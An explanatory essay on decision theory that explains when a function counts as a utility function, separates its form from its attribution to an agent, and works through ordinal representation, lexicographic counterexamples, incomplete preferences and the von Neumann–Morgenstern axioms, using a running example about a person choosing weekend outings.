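# What makes a function a utility function, and when a utility fitted to behaviour represents preferences

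## Preferences, choices and the two questions

A utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent might choose or care about, with higher numbers for the things the agent ranks higher. Economists use utility functions to model consumers, and decision theorists use them to work out what choosing well requires when an action's results are uncertain. In 2011, two commenters on the rationality forum LessWrong disagreed about what counts as one. The first held that any map from states of the world to numbers is a utility function, so any behaviour maximises some utility function. The second held that a function is not a utility function if somebody attaches it to a person afterwards, based on what the person did and did not do.

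That disagreement is partly about mathematics and partly about the person. Separating the two requires half a dozen terms that people tend to conflate in everyday speech.

### Options, outcomes and preferences

Suppose Nadia has a free Saturday and can choose between three outings: the beach, the museum and the cinema. An option is something she can do, such as going to the beach. An outcome is what follows if she does it. Going to the beach has more than one possible outcome, since she may spend the afternoon swimming or get caught in the rain. A world-state is a complete description of the world at one moment. The world-state at three o'clock includes where Nadia is, as well as what every clock reads and whether her brother has recovered from his cold.

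The description of an outcome can leave most of that out, though it is not obvious how much. In the textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman follows the economist Kenneth Arrow in requiring that it include "everything that matters to the agent". Hausman has no preference between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer when nothing more is specified. He does have one at seven in the morning with cereal, and another on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. So "the museum" has to stand for the whole outing as Nadia would find it, including the company and the weather. It also helps to assume at first that she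 knows how each outing would turn out, so that each option leads to exactly one outcome.

A preference is an agent's comparison of two such things by the agent's own standards. If Nadia likes the beach better than the museum, she has a preference, even if the museum would do her more good. Merely liking the beach is not a preference, because it involves no comparison.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define preferences precisely using an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives x and y, it offers three answers: I prefer x to y, I prefer y to x, or I regard them as equally desirable. Nadia's preferences are the answers she would give if she had to fill it in, whether or not she ever does. The questionnaire doesn't record intensity, so "I slightly prefer the beach" and "I love the beach and hate the museum" are both recorded as "I prefer the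 beach to the museum".

Economists record the answers with a single symbol, ≿. They write x ≿ y ("x is weakly preferred to y") when the agent prefers x or regards the two as equally desirable. The preference is strict if x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not, and the agent is indifferent if both hold. Together, these comparisons make up the agent's preference relation. Textbooks often gloss x ≿ y as "x is at least as good as y". Hausman finds this odd because it sounds like a judgement about how good x is, when the economist only wants to report the agent's attitude.

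Osborne and Rubinstein reserve the name "preference relation" for comparisons that are complete, meaning that every pair gets an answer, and transitive, meaning that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z then x ≿ z. Philosophers often use the term for any such set of comparisons, and then ask which properties it has. The wider usage is more convenient for asking whether an agent's comparisons can be given numbers at all, because real answers can lack these properties. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire of this kind online, with 36 questions about nine holiday packages. By April 2018 they had about 1,300 responses, and only 15% of them were free of intransitivities. A quarter of the respondents gave intransitive answers about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. The questionnaire is long and tiring, and people who learn that their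 answers are intransitive tend to be embarrassed and change them. Some of these results are therefore probably slips rather than settled attitudes, but they still show that we can't assume a person's answers are transitive.

Economists use "choice" to mean what Nadia does, though the word can also mean the deliberation beforehand. They take her constraints, beliefs and preferences to determine it. Preferences range much more widely than choices. Nadia can prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, to borrow one of Hausman's examples, but nothing she can choose would prevent one. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) accordingly treat preferences as a mental attitude "outside the context of any choice" and introduce a separate formal tool for behaviour in their next chapter, *Choice*.

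Even when an agent does choose, the choice can mislead an observer about the agent's preference. Suppose Nadia likes the beach best but has misread the timetable and thinks no trains are running, so she goes to the museum. She could have gone to the beach, and she did nothing irrational apart from reading the timetable carelessly. Hausman uses cases like this to argue against the idea that preferences can be inferred directly from choices.

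The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a different mistake, in which the chooser is right about what is available but the observer misdescribes the outcome. Someone who takes an apple when a banana is also on the table has not shown that she would rather have an apple, since she may have wanted to leave the banana for somebody else. Similarly, if Nadia goes to the museum because her sister will be there, "prefers museums to beaches" describes her attitude poorly and will be a poor guide to what she does on the Saturday when her sister is at the beach.

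### What it is for numbers to represent a preference

A function u that gives a number to every alternative represents a preference relation when, for every pair x and y,

x ≿ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y).

Osborne and Rubinstein then call u a utility function *for* that relation. On this definition, a function is a utility function only for a particular set of comparisons. Because the condition is "if and only if", a higher number has to go with a strict preference and equal numbers with indifference. A function that gives the most preferred outing the highest number can therefore still fail by misranking the others.

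Suppose Nadia ranks the beach above the museum and the museum above the cinema. Here are three assignments of numbers:

| Function | Beach | Museum | Cinema | Does it represent Nadia's preferences? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| v | 100 | 5 | −40 | Yes |
| w | 0 | 1 | 0 | No: it puts the museum first and ties the other two |

The functions u and v look different but carry the same information. Hausman explains why with the example of Jill, who lists the foods she might eat on lined paper, putting better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. She can number the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. Any such numbering is an ordinal utility function, in which only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

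Jill's ranking comes first, and the numbers are assigned to match it. She takes the banana over the apple because she prefers it, and the numbers don't explain why she does. Hausman warns in particular against answering that the banana has more utility, which treats utility as a substance that foods contain in different amounts. Osborne and Rubinstein make the same point about economic models that describe a person by a function and never mention her preferences. Such a model implies that her preferences *can* be derived from the function, but not that she derives them that way. Some people may do so, like a flat-hunter who scores each flat on a spreadsheet and ranks them by score. The definition allows for this, because it requires only that the numbers and the comparisons agree.

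A person's attitudes to the prizes, together with her beliefs about the chances of winning them, may well explain her attitude to a gamble. The utilities are an index of those attitudes, but it is easy to treat them as the explanation. *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2017) describes how students do this when they first meet expected utility, the average of the utilities of a gamble's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They add half the utility of $100 to half the utility of nothing and feel that they have explained why someone wants to bet $100 on a coin.

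Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, also presents utility as a description, defining a utility function as an abstract way of describing the relative degree to which an agent prefers some outcomes to others. Jill's rows don't contain enough information to determine that degree, and choices between gambles are needed to supply the rest.

The word "utility" once did mean something like a stuff, which helps explain the temptation to treat it as one. Some utilitarians thought of utility as a sensation, and in 1789 Jeremy Bentham gave it an intensity and a duration. Until around the end of the nineteenth century, economists largely agreed that people decide in pursuit of pleasure. They used utility to explain preference, so that a person preferred x to y if and only if x yielded her more utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,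 this changed with Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate procedure for measuring amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should make do with comparisons of more and less. That left preference as the basic notion. In the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and argued for dropping quantities of utility from economics altogether, though they still thought that people had real mental evaluations behind their purchases.

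Utilities that represent more than a ranking survived on a different basis, which Frank Ramsey had already worked out in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. Their utilities can represent how much more an agent prefers one thing to another. But they too derived utility from preferences, rather than preferences from utility as in the older view. So when economists today say that Nadia maximises utility, they mean only that she ranks no available outing above the one she takes, not that she wants utility in addition to swimming.

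Under the older meaning of utility, one would check a proposed utility function for Nadia against how much satisfaction each outing gave her. Under the modern meaning, one has to check it against her preferences, so it matters a good deal whether anyone knows what they are.

### Form and attribution

An observer who saw Nadia go to the museum and learned nothing else about her might write down the function w in the table. It assigns 1 to what she did and 0 to what she did not do.

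One question is whether w has the right form, and it does if only order matters. Osborne and Rubinstein show that ranking alternatives by any numerical function produces comparisons that are complete, because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive, because "greater than or equal to" is transitive among numbers. So w represents a valid preference relation, in which the museum comes first and the beach and the cinema are tied, and somebody may well have those preferences.

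Nadia does not have these preferences. She puts the beach first, and she is not indifferent between the beach and the cinema, so w is not her utility function, even though it has the right form. Whether w is hers is a question of attribution, and inspecting w cannot answer it, because w is the same function whether we are talking about Nadia or the lover of pottery.

An observer can also attribute preferences correctly when no utility function represents them. Nadia, for example, might prefer the beach to the museum, the museum to the cinema and the cinema to the beach when asked about two at a time, and stand by all three answers. An observer could record these preferences without error, but a utility function would have to give the beach a higher number than the museum, the museum a higher number than the cinema, and the cinema a higher number than the beach, which is impossible.

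How hard the test of form is to pass depends on what the numbers are used for. To rank three outings with known results, they need to meet very few conditions. To rank gambles by expected utility, they need to meet more, and the second LessWrong commenter also objected at that level to functions that take only the values 0 and 1. The attribution question would remain even if that objection failed.

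This has practical consequences when circumstances change. Suppose the museum is shut the following Saturday. The function w gives the beach and the cinema the same number, so it can't be used to predict where Nadia will go. Her actual preferences, together with her mistaken belief about the trains, imply that she will go to the cinema. An observer who ignored the belief could then fit both of her choices with a function that ranks the museum first, the cinema second and the beach last. That function would have the right form and match everything Nadia has done, but its predictions would go wrong once someone showed her the correct timetable.

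Much of this contrast shrinks if preferences are defined in terms of choice, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. He also proposed dropping mental states from the theory. If Nadia's preferences are just the pattern in her choices, an observer who matches the whole pattern cannot be wrong about what she prefers. But the whole pattern includes the choices she would make from other sets of outings and with better information, and two Saturdays show very little of it. Most economists have not followed Samuelson that far, and philosophers still dispute whether preferences cause choices or merely summarise them.

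## When a ranking of outcomes can be given numbers

A function can represent preferences only if they are complete and transitive, as comparisons of numbers always are. This is true whether preferences cause choices or merely summarise them. Preferences with both properties usually have a utility function, and exceptions arise only when there are a great many options.

### Counting the options below

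With finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough for a ranking to be given numbers. One way to do this is to give each option x the number of options that rank at or below it, including x itself. Nadia's beach gets 3, her museum 2 and her cinema 1.

This works for any finite set. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity everything at or below y is also at or below x, so x gets at least as high a number as y. If the preference is strict, x gets a higher number, because x's count includes x and y's doesn't. Conversely, if x's number is at least as high as y's, the agent can't strictly prefer y, so x ≿ y by completeness.

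Osborne and Rubinstein give the lowest-ranked options the number 1 and remove them, then give the lowest of the remaining options 2 and remove those, and continue until none are left. They apply this to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A customer wants above all to sit far back, and within a row she prefers to be further left, close to the exit. The worst seat gets 1 and the best gets 2,000. The far-right seat of each row gets one more than the far-left seat of the row in front, and that difference is enough to give distance from the screen absolute priority.

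The counting method can break down on infinite sets. If someone prefers later days and the calendar has no beginning, every day has infinitely many days below it. If the set is countable, meaning its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on, weights solve the problem. The nth option on the list gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and u(x) is the total weight of the options at or below x. The total never exceeds 1, and the argument for finite sets still works. Dean's lecture slides, *Utility Maximization 2*, instead go down the list and fit each new option's number in among those already assigned. This is always possible because there is another number between any two numbers.

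### A complete ranking with no utility function

Many sets are too large to list, such as the set of points in a square. World-states may form such a set if they include exact positions or temperatures.

Suppose an agent chooses among points (a, b), where a and b can be any real numbers from 0 to 1. Like the cinema customer, she has a strict priority. She prefers the point with the larger a and looks at b only to break ties. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. These preferences are complete and transitive, yet no real-valued function represents them.

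Suppose some function u represented these preferences. For every real number a from 0 to 1, the agent prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0), so u(a, 1) > u(a, 0), and these two values mark off an interval on the number line. If c is larger than a, she prefers (c, 0) to (a, 1), so u(c, 0) > u(a, 1), and the whole interval for c lies above the interval for a. So no two of these intervals overlap. Each contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), so we could assign a different rational to every real number from 0 to 1. But the rationals are countable and the real numbers from 0 to 1 are not, so u can't exist.

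The proof uses only two values of the second coordinate, and Dean states it in that form, so the tie-breaker can be as slight as whether a present has a ribbon. The proof also works without a second dimension. Suppose someone ranks all real numbers by their distance from zero and, between two numbers at the same distance, such as 5 and −5, prefers the positive one. The same proof applies, with one interval for each distance. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complains that finance textbooks get this wrong. He cites Fama and Miller, who assert that comparability and transitivity are sufficient for a utility function when the options are lists of real quantities. Varma calls this "totally false", even with a single good.

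These preferences are not obviously irrational, but no assignment of a single real number to each outcome can represent them. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that vectors, or lists of numbers, can represent them if one compares the vectors lexicographically. For the square this is trivial, since each point (a, b) can serve as its own utility.

### The extra condition

Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, shows that a real-valued utility function exists exactly when the options include a countable order-dense subset. This is a countable set Z of options such that whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≿ z ≿ y. Z must contain enough options to separate any two that the agent ranks differently, but few enough to list in a sequence.

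A variant of the weighting method shows why such a set is sufficient. Each member of Z has a weight, as before. An option x's score is the total weight of every z that ties with x, plus twice the total weight of every z strictly below x. If x ≻ y, every member of Z adds at least as much to x's score as to y's. The z that lies between them adds strictly more to x's, since it can't tie with both. The square has no such set. The only options between (a, 1) and (a, 0) have the same first coordinate, so Z would need a separate member for every value of a, and there are too many values to list.

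Economists usually assume continuity, which is easier to interpret. Preferences are continuous if, whenever x ≻ y, x is still preferred to y after any small enough changes to both. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that every continuous, complete and transitive ranking on a second countable space has a continuous utility function (as stated in Andrikopoulos, 2020, *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations*). Second countability is a technical limit on the size of a space. The square satisfies it, as does any space of bundles of finitely many goods.

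If preferences on the square are continuous, the points with rational coordinates form a countable order-dense subset. If x ≻ y, then by continuity the straight line from x to y must pass through a point ranked strictly between them. Options close enough to that point are also ranked strictly between x and y, and some of those have rational coordinates. Lexicographic preferences are not continuous, because the agent prefers (½, 1) to (½, 0), but if the first coordinate of (½, 1) falls by any amount, she prefers (½, 0).

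A utility function can represent preferences that aren't continuous. For example, someone who cares only whether a room is warmer than 20 degrees has discontinuous preferences, and the function that gives 1 to warmer rooms and 0 to all others represents them.

An observer could never detect an agent violating the extra condition. Any record of comparisons covers finitely many options, and if the record is complete and transitive, we can construct a function that matches it by assigning each option the number of options ranked below it.

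### From numbers back to rankings

Going from a function to a ranking is much easier. Any function f that assigns a real number to each member of a set X defines a ranking in which x ≿ y exactly when f(x) ≥ f(y). This ranking is complete and transitive because ≥ is complete and transitive on the real numbers, and f represents it by definition. The proof assumes nothing else about X or f, so the result holds even if X is uncountable and however irregular f is.

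For example, let f be the number of clocks that show the right time in a world-state. This is a utility function for someone who only wants as many clocks as possible to be right. So the LessWrong commenter who counted every map from states to numbers as a utility function was right as far as the ordinal test goes. That test can't rule out any function on world-states until we specify whose ranking the function has to match. The clock function would fail for Nadia if she ranked any two world-states differently from how their clock counts rank them.

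If one function represents an agent's preferences, infinitely many others do too. Suppose u represents them and g is strictly increasing, so that larger inputs always give larger outputs. Then g(u(x)) ≥ g(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), so the transformed function represents the same preferences. Conversely, any two functions that represent the same preferences put the options in the same order, so a strictly increasing transformation turns the values of one into the values of the other. Economists say that ordinal utility is unique up to increasing transformations.

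This limits what we can do with the numbers. Cubing Nadia's 3, 2 and 1 gives 27, 8 and 1. The average for the beach and the cinema was 2, the same as the museum's number, but after cubing it is 14, above the museum's 8. So we can't tell from the ordinal numbers whether Nadia would swap the museum for a coin flip between the beach and the cinema.

### Unranked options

Completeness has had doubters from the start. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) point out in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" as an idealisation. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without it. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of people, but he found completeness "hard to accept even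 from the normative viewpoint". Defenders of completeness have replied with money-pump arguments, in which an agent makes a series of trades that leads to a sure loss.

An agent's preferences can easily be incomplete when it has several criteria and no rate of exchange between them. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, mentions car buyers, who weigh price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. Suppose Nadia scores cars out of ten on only two criteria, safety and cheapness. She weakly prefers one car to another only if it scores at least as well on both. Osborne and Rubinstein call this the unanimity rule, and note that it is always transitive but often incomplete.

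| Car | Safety | Cheapness | Safety + cheapness | Safety + 3 × cheapness | Safety + 5 × cheapness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 11 | 23 | 35 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 29 |

Nadia prefers B to C because B is both safer and cheaper. She doesn't rank A against either of them, which is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent between A and B, and between A and C, transitivity would make her indifferent between B and C, but she prefers B.

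No single function can represent these preferences, because any number it gave A would be higher than, lower than or equal to B's. A function can still be consistent with the preferences she has, if it gives a higher number to any option she strictly prefers to another and equal numbers to options between which she is indifferent. All three weighted sums in the table do this, since each puts B above C, but one puts A first, one second and one last. Andrikopoulos explains that, for such a function, u(x) ≥ u(y) implies only that the agent does not strictly prefer y to x. The function is still useful for choosing, because the agent strictly prefers no other option to one that maximises it. In the table, the top option is always A or B, never C.

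To represent everything, including the gaps, one needs a set of functions. A set U is a multi-utility representation of the preferences when

x ≿ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

For Nadia's cars, U can contain just the safety score and the cheapness score. She prefers one car to another when both scores rank it higher, and has no preference between them when the scores rank them in opposite orders.

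A set of functions can represent any transitive ranking in which each option is at least as good as itself. For each option z, let one function give 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity every function that gives 1 to y also gives 1 to x, so x never scores lower than y. If x ≿ y fails, the function for y gives 1 to y and 0 to x. Even lexicographic preferences on the square can be represented this way, but only with uncountably many functions.

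The requirements are stricter for lotteries, where each function in the set has to rank them by expected utility. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the main theorem in 2004. If preferences are transitive, satisfy a strong continuity condition and obey independence, an axiom about mixing lotteries, then some set of utility functions represents them, meaning that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. They assumed that the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as the square, and left open whether a corresponding result holds for lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from an arbitrary set of outcomes. Leonetti shows that it holds if the set of outcomes is countable and fails otherwise.

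The representation doesn't establish that the members of U stand for different people, or for different sides of one person. Leonetti offers a reading of this sort, in which the agent is unsure of her future tastes and each function stands for one taste she might have. That may be true of some agents, but we could add the plain sum of safety and cheapness to Nadia's set without changing any comparison, and she has never thought of adding the two scores.

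### Choosing without a preference

It is hard to see from an agent's choices that she can't rank some options, because she usually has to take one anyway. The questionnaire that Osborne and Rubinstein use doesn't show this either, because it has no box for "I can't rank these".

Suppose a dealer shows Nadia the cars two at a time and insists that she pick one. She picks B over C because she prefers it. For A against B and for A against C, she tosses a coin. There are four equally likely results:

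- A wins both tosses. Her choices fit the ranking A, B, C.
- A loses to B and beats C. They fit B, A, C.
- A loses both. They fit B, C, A.
- A beats B and loses to C. Her choices now form a cycle, and no utility function fits them.

In three cases out of four, an observer ends up with a complete, transitive ranking and a utility function that matches every choice. The ranking depends on the coin, and in each of these cases the observer credits Nadia with two preferences that she doesn't have. In the remaining case, the observer wrongly concludes that her preferences are intransitive. If she is also allowed to answer "equally desirable", and does so whenever she can't rank two cars, her answers violate transitivity every time. Some of the intransitive answers to Osborne and Rubinstein's online questionnaire may have come about this way, but we can't tell from the answers alone.

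A habit of settling indifference the same way each time is harder to detect than a coin toss. If Nadia always takes the safer car when she has no preference, her choices will be consistent, and an observer will conclude that she ranks it first.

Offers to swap can help distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference. Leonetti cites work that connects incompleteness with status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one already has. Nadia might refuse to exchange A for B if she owned A, and also refuse to exchange B for A if she owned B. A function fitted to either refusal alone could rank the car she owns above the other. An observer who saw both refusals could still attribute them to indifference, but not if she kept refusing when the dealer added a small discount to whichever car she didn't own.

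## What risk adds: expected utility and its axioms

We can't tell from ordinal utilities for Nadia's outings whether she would swap the museum for a coin flip between the beach and the cinema, but we can ask her. If her answers to such questions meet certain consistency conditions, they determine utilities that contain more information than a ranking.

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is a lottery that gives it probability 1. Suppose for now that there are finitely many outcomes and that Nadia knows the probabilities. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* admits, this is rare outside casinos, and people usually have to form their own estimates. A function u on outcomes is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for her preferences when, for all lotteries p and q,

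p ≿ q if and only if Σ p(c)u(c) ≥ Σ q(c)u(c).

Here p(c) is the probability of outcome c under p, and each sum runs over all outcomes. The sum for p is the expected utility of p, written U(p). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act in the same way, so an act such as leaving an umbrella at home can be treated as a lottery between getting wet and staying dry with free hands.

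There are two functions here. The small u assigns numbers to outcomes, and the capital U assigns numbers to lotteries by averaging u.

### The four axioms

Write ap + (1−a)r for the lottery that gives p with probability a and r otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, in a common modern form, are these:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | p ≿ q or q ≿ p |
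| Transitivity | The comparisons form a consistent order | If p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r |
| Continuity | Small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference | If p ≻ q ≻ r, then ap + (1−a)r ≻ q ≻ bp + (1−b)r for some a and b strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | For a above 0 and up to 1, p ≿ q if and only if ap + (1−a)r ≿ aq + (1−a)r |

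Completeness and transitivity carry over from the ordinal case but now apply to infinitely many lotteries, even if there are only three outings. Transitivity is also more demanding than it looks. *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) describes someone who is indifferent between any two sums of money that differ by at most some tiny amount. If her preferences are transitive, she must be indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars, because a series of tiny steps leads from one to the other.

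Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely worse than others. Suppose Nadia prefers the beach to the museum, and the museum to dying in a train crash. Continuity implies that she would accept some chance of a crash, perhaps one in a hundred million, to go to the beach rather than to a museum she could reach without risk. If she refused at every probability above zero, she would be giving safety strict priority, as in the lexicographic rankings. The continuity condition in Debreu's theorem concerned small changes to the options themselves, while this one varies only the probabilities, so the outcomes don't have to be similar.

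Suppose Nadia's outing depends on the toss of a possibly biased coin. If it lands tails, she goes to the cinema. If it lands heads, she goes to the beach or the museum, whichever she picked beforehand. Her pick only matters if the coin lands heads, so independence requires her to pick the beach if she prefers it to the museum. MIT OpenCourseWare describes this as a kind of "dynamic consistency", since an agent who satisfies the axiom would not change her mind after the toss.

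Writing a lottery as just a probability for each outcome involves a further assumption, that a lottery whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries is identical to a one-stage lottery with the same final chances. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this as a fifth axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. Someone who preferred two draws to one because they enjoyed the suspense would violate it.

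### Measuring utilities with lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if some function u represents them by expected utility. The proof also gives a method for finding u.

Suppose Nadia's best outing, the beach, has a utility of 1, and her worst, the cinema, has a utility of 0. She can choose either the museum for certain or a lottery that gives the beach with probability t and otherwise the cinema. She chooses the museum at t = 0, where the lottery is just the cinema, and the lottery at t = 1, where it is the beach. If she is indifferent at t = 0.7, then u(museum) = 0.7.

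The axioms guarantee exactly one such point. Independence implies that she prefers a higher chance of the beach to a lower one, so she can't be indifferent at two values of t, and she must switch from the museum to the lottery somewhere. If she still preferred the museum at the switching point, then by continuity she would also prefer it at a slightly higher t, so the switch would come later. If she preferred the lottery there, she would also prefer it at a slightly lower t, so the switch would come earlier. By completeness, she must therefore be indifferent at that point.

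Suppose a lottery L gives Nadia a 25% chance of the beach, a 50% chance of the museum and a 25% chance of the cinema. She is indifferent between the museum and a 70% chance of the beach, so by independence we can replace the museum in L with that lottery. This adds 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to her original 0.25 chance of the beach, for a total of 0.60. L's expected utility is also 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.60.

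In this way, we can reduce every lottery to one between the best and the worst outcome. The original lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in the reduced lottery. Since Nadia prefers a higher chance of the beach, she ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

| Lottery | Beach | Museum | Cinema | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Museum for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
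| L | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| M | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

So Nadia would not swap the museum for the coin flip. The ranking of L and M depends on the exact number for the museum, because L gives a higher chance of the best outing but also of the worst. If she had switched at 0.9 instead of 0.7, M would have scored 0.72 and L 0.70.

The method also works for outcomes outside the original range. Suppose Nadia hears about a concert that she prefers to the beach, and is indifferent between the beach for certain and an even chance of the concert or the cinema. Half of u(concert) must then equal 1, so u(concert) = 2.

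The other direction of the theorem is easier to prove. Anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility has complete and transitive preferences, because she is comparing numbers. Small changes in probability make only small changes in expected utility, so continuity holds. Mixing p and q with the same r multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by a without changing which is larger, so independence holds. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) formalises the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof.

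Schwarz describes the measurement as applying the rule of maximising expected utility backwards. We normally use the rule to work out what an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires. Here we fix her beliefs by telling her the probabilities, then infer her desires from her choices. The result is therefore reliable only to the extent that she trusts those probabilities. If Nadia suspects that the draw is rigged against her, the 0.7 partly reflects her suspicion.

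### What the numbers mean

Any two numbers would have worked for the beach and the cinema in place of 1 and 0, as long as the beach got the larger one. The lotteries would then determine the other values. Two functions u and v therefore represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when v is a positive affine transformation of u, meaning v = au + b, where a is positive.

With a = 100 and b = −20, for example, Nadia's utilities become 80 for the beach, 50 for the museum and −20 for the cinema. The ratio of the beach's utility to the museum's changes from about 1.4 to 1.6, so that ratio means nothing, and neither does the minus sign. But the difference between the beach and the museum is still three-sevenths of the difference between the museum and the cinema (0.3/0.7 = 30/70). Temperature scales work similarly. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice ten, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit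 are 68 and 50.

The ratio gives the odds Nadia needs. She will give up the museum for a gamble between the beach and the cinema if the odds in favour of the beach are better than 7 to 3. It is less clear that the ratio measures how much more she likes one outing than another. A timid person who liked the museum only slightly better than the cinema might switch at a 0.7 chance of the beach, and so might a bold person who liked the museum almost as much as the beach. Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed little more for their numbers. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectations it is legitimate to calculate.

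Once risk is involved, a transformation that preserves only the order of the utilities can change the preferences they represent. Squaring Nadia's utilities lowers the museum's to 0.49, just below the coin flip's 0.5, so the squared function represents someone who would accept the swap that Nadia refuses.

### What the theorem needs from its options

In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved a more general version of the theorem for any set whose members one can mix. They wrote xλy for the mixture with a share λ of x and the rest y. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, gives their three rules:

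- x1y = x, so a mixture that is all x is just x.
- xλy = y(1−λ)x, so it doesn't matter which ingredient comes first.
- (xλy)μy = x(λμ)y, so adding more y to a mixture of x and y only dilutes the x.

A set with such an operation is called a mixture set, or mixture space. Herstein and Milnor showed that preferences on a mixture set have a linear utility function, one where U(xλy) = λU(x) + (1−λ)U(y), if they are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy a weak form of independence. In Qin and Shubik's (2015) version, this weak form requires only that if x and z are equally good, then an even mixture of x and y is as good as an even mixture of z and y. Denti derives the expected utility theorem as a corollary. If u(c) is the utility U gives to getting c for certain, then by linearity U(p) is the average of u under p.

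The three rules are also weaker than the full reduction of compound lotteries. Suppose a lottery gives a quarter chance of $1 and a three-quarters chance of a ticket that pays $1 with probability one-third and $2 with probability two-thirds. The rules reduce this to an even chance of $1 or $2. But with three different prizes, two compound lotteries can have the same final chances without being equal under the rules. Mongin believed he was the first decision theorist to point out that the theorem doesn't need the full reduction principle, though he doubted that weakening it gains much. He also notes that chemical mixing doesn't always follow the rules, since two different petrols, each with an octane number of 100, can combine to make one with an octane number of 105.

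World-states can't themselves be mixed in the way the theorem requires, so the mixtures are lotteries over them. A Saturday split between the beach and the cinema is another outing, not a mixture of the two. The theorem therefore provides a utility function on world-states only when an agent has preferences among these lotteries.

### Functions that take only the values 0 and 1

The LessWrong dispute, in the comments on the post *morality is not about willpower*, depended at one point on the difference between u and U. It concerned functions that assign 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else. The commenter who rejected them argued that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function assigns numbers to lotteries and that its range must be an interval of real numbers, so a function whose only values are 0 and 1 would violate the axioms.

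An expected utility function on lotteries can't take exactly two values, 0 and 1. If U(p) = 1 and U(q) = 0, then by linearity U gives the mixture ap + (1−a)q the value a, so it takes every value between 0 and 1. A two-valued function can't even represent the ranking of an agent who satisfies the axioms and prefers p to q, because she must rank an even mixture of the two strictly between them, which requires three values. An agent who is indifferent between all lotteries also satisfies the axioms, but the function that represents her preferences is constant, so it never takes both values.

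But the other commenter had defined a utility function as a map from world-states to numbers, and the argument doesn't work for functions on outcomes. For example, a student who only cares about passing an exam could have a utility function u that is 1 for every outcome in which she passes and 0 for every outcome in which she fails. The expected utility U of a lottery is then her probability of passing, so U can take any value from 0 to 1 even though u takes only two values.

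The student's preferences also satisfy all four axioms. She can compare any two probabilities, and the comparisons are transitive. Suppose p, q and r give her a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of passing. Mixing a little of r into p still leaves her with something better than q, and mixing a little of p into r still leaves her with something worse than q, as continuity requires. If p gives her a better chance than q, then p mixed with r gives her a better chance than q mixed with r in the same proportion, as independence requires. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, since a positive affine transformation can turn any function with exactly two values into one whose values are 0 and 1.

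The function w, which gave the museum 1 and the beach and the cinema 0, therefore has the right form even for choices between gambles. It represents a pottery lover who cares only about getting to the museum. If she can have either a 51% chance of the museum with the cinema otherwise, or a 50% chance of the museum with the beach otherwise, she takes the 51% chance. Nadia chooses the beach gamble by a wide margin, because by her utilities it is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, while the cinema gamble is worth 0.51 × 0.7 = 0.357. So w is wrong about Nadia's gambles too.

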